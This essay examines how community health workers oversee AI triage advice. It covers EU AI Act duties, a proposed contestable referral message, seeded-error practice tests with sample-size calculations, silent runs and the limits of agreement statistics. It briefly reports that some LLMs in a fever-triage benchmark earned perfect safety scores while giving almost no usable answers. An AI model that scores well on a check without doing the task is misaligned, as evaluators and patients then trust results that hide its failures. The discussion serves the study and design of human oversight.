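*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* argues that Article 14 doesn't deal with people's limited attention. It also describes a paradox in which people trust a more accurate system more, and so are less likely to notice when it fails. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it.

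But the EU AI Act puts the duty of human oversight on organisations. Article 14 sets out what developers must build. The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises Article 26(2) as requiring organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority. By that standard, a programme that assigned oversight to an ASHA after a 15-minute introduction would have failed in its duty, and naming her as the overseer would be evidence against the programme.

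This is a good answer to the claim that the law itself blames the worker. It helps her less in practice, because the organisation investigating a death usually also employs her and holds the records. Article 26 also doesn't apply in most places where CHWs use AI.

A programme can still set out in its rules, before anything goes wrong, who is responsible for what. The worker would be responsible for examining the patient, entering the facts honestly and asking for help when she is unsure. The programme would be responsible for the threshold, the training and making sure someone answers when she calls. The supplier would be responsible for faults in the software. At Penda, an officer who gave an injection because her patient was vomiting everything, and recorded why, would then keep her place in the ranking even if the alert stayed red.

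## What would a contestable triage message look like, and how would one test it?

A contestable triage message gives the worker an action, the facts behind it, the facts that are missing, the findings that would change the advice, and someone to call. A programme can test it by mixing wrong messages into practice cases and counting how many wrong messages and how many right ones workers reject. None of the studies described here tested a complete message like this with CHWs, so the example below is a proposal.

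### A girl who is breathing fast

A CHW visits a 14-month-old girl with a cough and a temperature of 38.6°C, and counts 46 breaths in a minute. The app first asks about danger signs. The girl is drinking, has had no fits and wakes easily, and her chest doesn't pull in when she breathes. The app then shows "Pneumonia, 78%. Refer."

The advice is probably sound, because WHO classifies 40 or more breaths a minute as fast at this age. Many programmes let trained CHWs treat fast breathing at home with an antibiotic if the child has no danger signs, but the workers in this example don't carry antibiotics, so the girl needs the clinic. But the message gives the worker no way to discover a mistake. If she had counted 26 breaths and typed 46, or counted while the girl was crying, the screen would look the same. The message also leaves out whether the trip can wait until tomorrow.

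Here is a better version, with the kind of evidence behind each line:

| Line on the screen | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| "Take her to the clinic today." | Indirect field evidence that families act on firm, urgent referrals |
| "Why: 46 breaths a minute. At 14 months, 40 or more is fast." | Experiments with other groups, and requests from ASHAs |
| "Not known: medicines today, malaria test." | Judgement alone |
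| "Was she crying? Count again when she is calm. If under 40, call before you change the plan." | Experiments on checking advice, and a calculation about cancelled referrals |
| "Go at once if she cannot drink, has a fit, is hard to wake, or her chest pulls in." | Clinical guidelines |
| "Nurse Mary", with her number | Experience with two chatbots that passed questions to experts |
| "No answer by 2 pm? Go." | Judgement alone |

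The breathing count has the best support. It is quick to check, and ease of checking made explanations useful in the earlier experiments. ASHAs have also asked for this kind of reason.

There is much less evidence for the "not known" line. Missing facts clearly lead to bad advice, as they did for the British volunteers and in Kano, but nobody has shown that listing them helps. Here neither missing fact would make the trip unnecessary, since a child with malaria can also have pneumonia, so there is no reason to delay the advice by asking about them. I'd still keep the line, because it might correct a worker's belief that the advice takes everything into account. Last Mile Health's *AI in service of community health* (2026) argues that technology must protect CHWs' agency, trust and expertise. That principle supports showing them the gaps, but it isn't evidence that doing so helps patients.

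The new message leaves out the percentage because workers may misread it, and the disease name because a worker who reads "pneumonia" may stop thinking about malaria. But parents may want a name for what is wrong, and the clinic will want to know which disease the tool flagged, so the app could put "possible pneumonia" in the referral note.

The message now runs to about 70 words, which is a lot for a worker who reads slowly. The app could show the first line in large type and read it aloud, with the danger signs next and the rest one tap away. Before any larger test, ten workers could explain in their own words what they would do. A test this small would probably reveal common misunderstandings but miss many rare ones. If 30% of all workers misunderstand a line, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten will. If only 5% do, the chance is 40%.

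### Planting errors in practice cases

A seeded-error test turns the practice on old cases suggested for refresher sessions into a measurement. It could work like this:

1. Collect past cases in which somebody knows what was really wrong with the child.
2. Run the tool on them and keep most of its right messages.
3. Add wrong messages of the kinds the tool has actually produced, including both missed referrals and needless ones.
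4. Give each worker a random selection, and tell her that some of the advice is wrong but not how much.
5. Record whether she follows the advice, rejects it or calls the nurse, and what she would do with the child.
6. Show her the right answers at the end.

The programme should then report two rates:

- wrong advice rejected = wrong messages she rejects ÷ wrong messages she sees;
- right advice rejected = right messages she rejects ÷ right messages she sees.

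Either rate is easy to make perfect by itself, since a worker who rejects all advice catches every error and one who follows all of it never rejects good advice. A single safety score had the same weakness in a test of AI models on fever triage. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) gave six LLMs written cases based on patterns in 1,200 real visits to 19 health centres in Oyo State, Nigeria. All six got a perfect safety score, meaning they never changed "refer now" to "treat here" for a critical case. But two of them had almost no accuracy because they didn't give their answers in the required format, and a model that rarely gives a usable answer will rarely make that unsafe change.

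The test should count calls to the nurse separately, because a call may save a child when the advice is wrong but mostly just takes ten minutes of the nurse's time when it is right. The test should also record the worker's final decision, because she may reject the tool's mistake and then make one of her own.

The 200 cases from Gabriel and colleagues could be a template for practice cases because they cover eight kinds of feverish illness. But they are synthetic, so no real child's outcome confirms the right answers. Records from children whom CHWs have seen would be better. Ebbs, Denish and colleagues recruited 636 such children to develop a model of who needs admission to a health centre, and a study like that could supply both the facts from the visit and the child's outcome.

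Written cases also make some errors too easy to catch. If the case mentions fever syrup, the worker doesn't have to think to ask about it. A trainer could instead play the mother and mention the syrup only if asked. AI role-play like that examined in *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) might cost less, but workers should know that the practice chatbot can also be wrong about the case.

### How many errors are enough?

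Suppose that workers reject 60% of the planted errors they see. How much this result means depends on the number of errors:

| Wrong messages shown | Rejected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

A programme that tests its workers on only ten errors can't tell whether they catch most mistakes or miss most of them. Even a perfect score on ten cases leaves a lot of doubt. *Aletheia* (2026) describes offline diagnostic software that runs on an ordinary laptop, for health workers in sub-Saharan Africa. The right diagnosis was among its top three suggestions in all ten test cases, but the confidence interval ran from 72.2% to 100%. The perfect safety scores in *IyàwóBench* have a much narrower interval, 96.4% to 100%, but they are still compatible with sending home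 36 of every 1,000 critical patients.

For an estimate within *d* of the true rate *p*, the number of answers needed is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*².

With *p* at 60% and *d* at 10 percentage points, the formula gives 92 answers to wrong messages. It assumes that the answers are independent, but a worker who misses one error is likely to miss others. Multiplying *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* corrects for this, where *m* is the number of errors each worker sees and *ρ* measures how alike one worker's answers are, from 0 to 1. If each worker sees five errors and *ρ* is 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, and the test needs 166 answers, or 34 workers. The workers shouldn't all see the same five errors, because the result would mostly describe those five.

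The test also needs a precise estimate of how often workers reject right advice. Suppose each of the 34 workers also sees 20 right messages and rejects one of them on average. The observed rejection rate is 5%, with an interval of about 2.5% to 10% after the same correction. By the break-even condition for Kano and Nairobi, when a tenth of the tool's advice is wrong, workers who catch 60% of errors do more good than harm only if they reject less than 6.7% of right advice. The interval includes rates on both sides of that threshold, so the test could give a usable estimate of how often workers catch errors and still not settle whether their disagreement helps.

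Comparing the short message with the longer one takes more people. A programme would need about 34 workers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of errors caught, and about 139 in each group for a rise from 50% to 60%. One worker's score from a single session is far too uncertain to decide whether they pass, since someone who catches three of five errors could have a true rate anywhere from 23% to 88%.

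The share of messages that are wrong also affects how well people spot the errors. In a 2005 laboratory experiment on visual search, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In the example above, a fifth of the messages are wrong, so workers would probably catch a larger share of the errors than with a tool that is wrong one time in twenty. A programme could plant errors at that lower rate, but showing each worker five of them would take 100 cases. At three minutes a case, this would take five hours and have to be spread over several refresher sessions.

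### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports test screeners during ordinary work with software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, she gets a message that the threat was fake and checks the bag again. The software also notifies her if she misses it. Supervisors learn how often she catches these threats, and she gets practice at finding something she may never see in a real bag.

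Showing a baggage screener a fake gun is safe because the gun exists only on the screen and the bag is still there. A false "treat at home" message, however, could stop a sick child from getting care. If a programme planted that message for 20 seriously ill children, and workers followed wrong advice as often as the ASHAs in Rajasthan said they would (60%), 12 of the children would stay at home.

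Seeded errors should stay in practice sessions, because families would bear the risk and haven't agreed to it. Even if the app revealed each error as soon as the worker tapped "accept", as the airport software does, she may already have told the mother that the girl is fine and would have to take it back. The phone might also lose power before the correction appeared. Even if every correction arrived, a worker who is used to drills might mistake a real warning for another drill.

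Testing with practice cases is less realistic. Workers who know they are practising will probably look harder for mistakes, and they don't face pressure from families, such as a grandmother objecting to the bus fare. A programme can check how much this matters by reviewing a sample of real visits, where the tool's mistakes occur naturally.

### Running the tool silently

A programme has to know what errors its tool makes before it can plant realistic ones. It can find out by running the tool silently, as Penda did for its comparison group, so that nobody involved in the child's care sees the advice. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) announced a trial of this kind in Rwanda to assess whether an AI assistant could help CHWs diagnose and treat common problems and avoid unnecessary referrals.

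Evaluators need a comparison for the silent advice, such as a nurse's separate examination (the approach in Kano) or a follow-up visit a week later. A silent run can also show how often the tool would decline to answer and how many patients it would send to the clinic each day. If it would refer 40 patients a day to a clinic that can see 25, the programme can fix the mismatch before any family makes the trip.

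These runs must be long because serious illness is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 feverish children need urgent care and the tool identifies 18 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the confidence interval is 70% to 97%, so a mediocre tool could easily look good in a run of that size.

Silent testing also has an ethical limit. If the tool flags a child as urgent and the worker sends her home, somebody should review the case that day. A nurse not involved in the visit could do this and phone the family if she also judges the case urgent. The test would no longer be silent for a few children, but without this review, nobody would read the tool's warning about a sick child.

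Practice cases measure how workers respond to the tool's advice, which a silent run can't show because it measures only the tool.

### High agreement in Uganda

*Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, August 2026) reports on an AI system for tracking feverish illness in four districts. The system's results largely matched the judgements of Village Health Teams, Uganda's volunteer CHWs. It is unclear whether the volunteers made their judgements before seeing the AI's results. If they saw the results first, high agreement might mean only that they accepted them.

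Here are three invented pilots with 1,000 cases each. All three would report 90% agreement:

| What happened | Both right | Both wrong | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker and AI judged separately, and both were usually right | 897 | 3 | 100 |
| Both tended to make the same mistakes | 750 | 150 | 100 |
| The worker usually copied the AI, which was often wrong | 700 | 200 | 100 |

Some agreement also comes from chance. If a worker and an AI each picked 10% of children for referral at random, they would still agree on about 82% of the children, mostly on who could stay at home. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, then dividing by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction can be large. *Analysing 3429 digital supervisory interactions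 between Community Health Workers* reports that software for sorting messages between CHWs and their supervisors matched human coders 73% to 78% of the time, but kappa was only 0.51 to 0.56. Kappa doesn't detect copying, however, so a worker who copies every answer from the AI scores 1.

A worker and an AI can both read a malaria rapid test correctly and agree that a child has malaria when her fever has another cause. The test detects proteins from the malaria parasite and can stay positive for weeks after treatment. In a national survey of 7,754 Ugandan children under five, 18.3% tested positive by rapid test but only 9.5% by microscope, according to *False-positive Malaria Rapid Diagnostic Tests are Prevalent Among Children*. At least 48% of the positive rapid tests therefore came from children who tested negative by microscope. Some of those children may still have had malaria, because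 microscopy can miss light infections.

The health worker and the software could also misread the same strip. *Evaluating the performance of an artificial intelligence* (2025) found strong overall agreement between a trained panel and HealthPulse AI, which reads photographs of rapid tests. But the odds that the software recognised a positive test were about a fiftieth as high when the line was faint as when it was clear. If it recognised 98% of positive tests with clear lines, it would recognise only about half of those with faint ones. People may well miss faint lines too, and the worker and the software would then agree that a positive test was negative.

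The order of the readings is easy to control. For *Accuracy of recording of malaria rapid diagnostic test results* (2025), researchers at 16 Ugandan health facilities photographed each test as soon as the health worker had interpreted it, and an outside panel then read the photograph, so the worker couldn't copy the panel. A disagreement pointed to a possible mistake. *Assessing the accuracy of the recording and reporting*, a study in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Uganda, used a similar panel and also recorded the diagnosis and treatment, so researchers can check whether a correct reading led to the right medicine. Neither panel could tell from a photograph whether the child had malaria.

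These details will matter more as such tools spread. Medic (2025), a non-profit that makes software for health workers, announced that it would add HealthPulse AI to the digital systems that guide 106,320 CHWs in Kenya and 16,297 in Uganda. If the app shows the AI's reading before asking for the worker's, the programme could collect millions of agreements that provide very little information.

Reviewers should sample agreements as well as overrides. In the second invented pilot, reviewing only the 100 disagreements would miss all 150 shared mistakes, while a random sample of 100 agreements would contain about 17 of them.

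### Reporting the first live study

Once a tool has done well in silent trials and practice sessions, a programme can try it with a small number of real patients. Vasey and colleagues published DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for this stage, in 2022, with 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Under the guideline, researchers should describe, among other things, who the users were, how they learned to use the tool, which software version they used, and what errors and malfunctions occurred. They should also report how far users agreed with the AI, when and why they departed from its advice, and whether the advice changed their minds.

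DECIDE-AI doesn't set a pass mark, so a study can report every item and still have too few workers to show whether they catch mistakes. For a triage tool, researchers should also report the two rejection rates from practice and whether the worker recorded her own judgement before the advice appeared. During the first weeks, a nurse should phone the family of every child whom both the worker and the tool kept at home, because a mistake they share won't show up as a disagreement.
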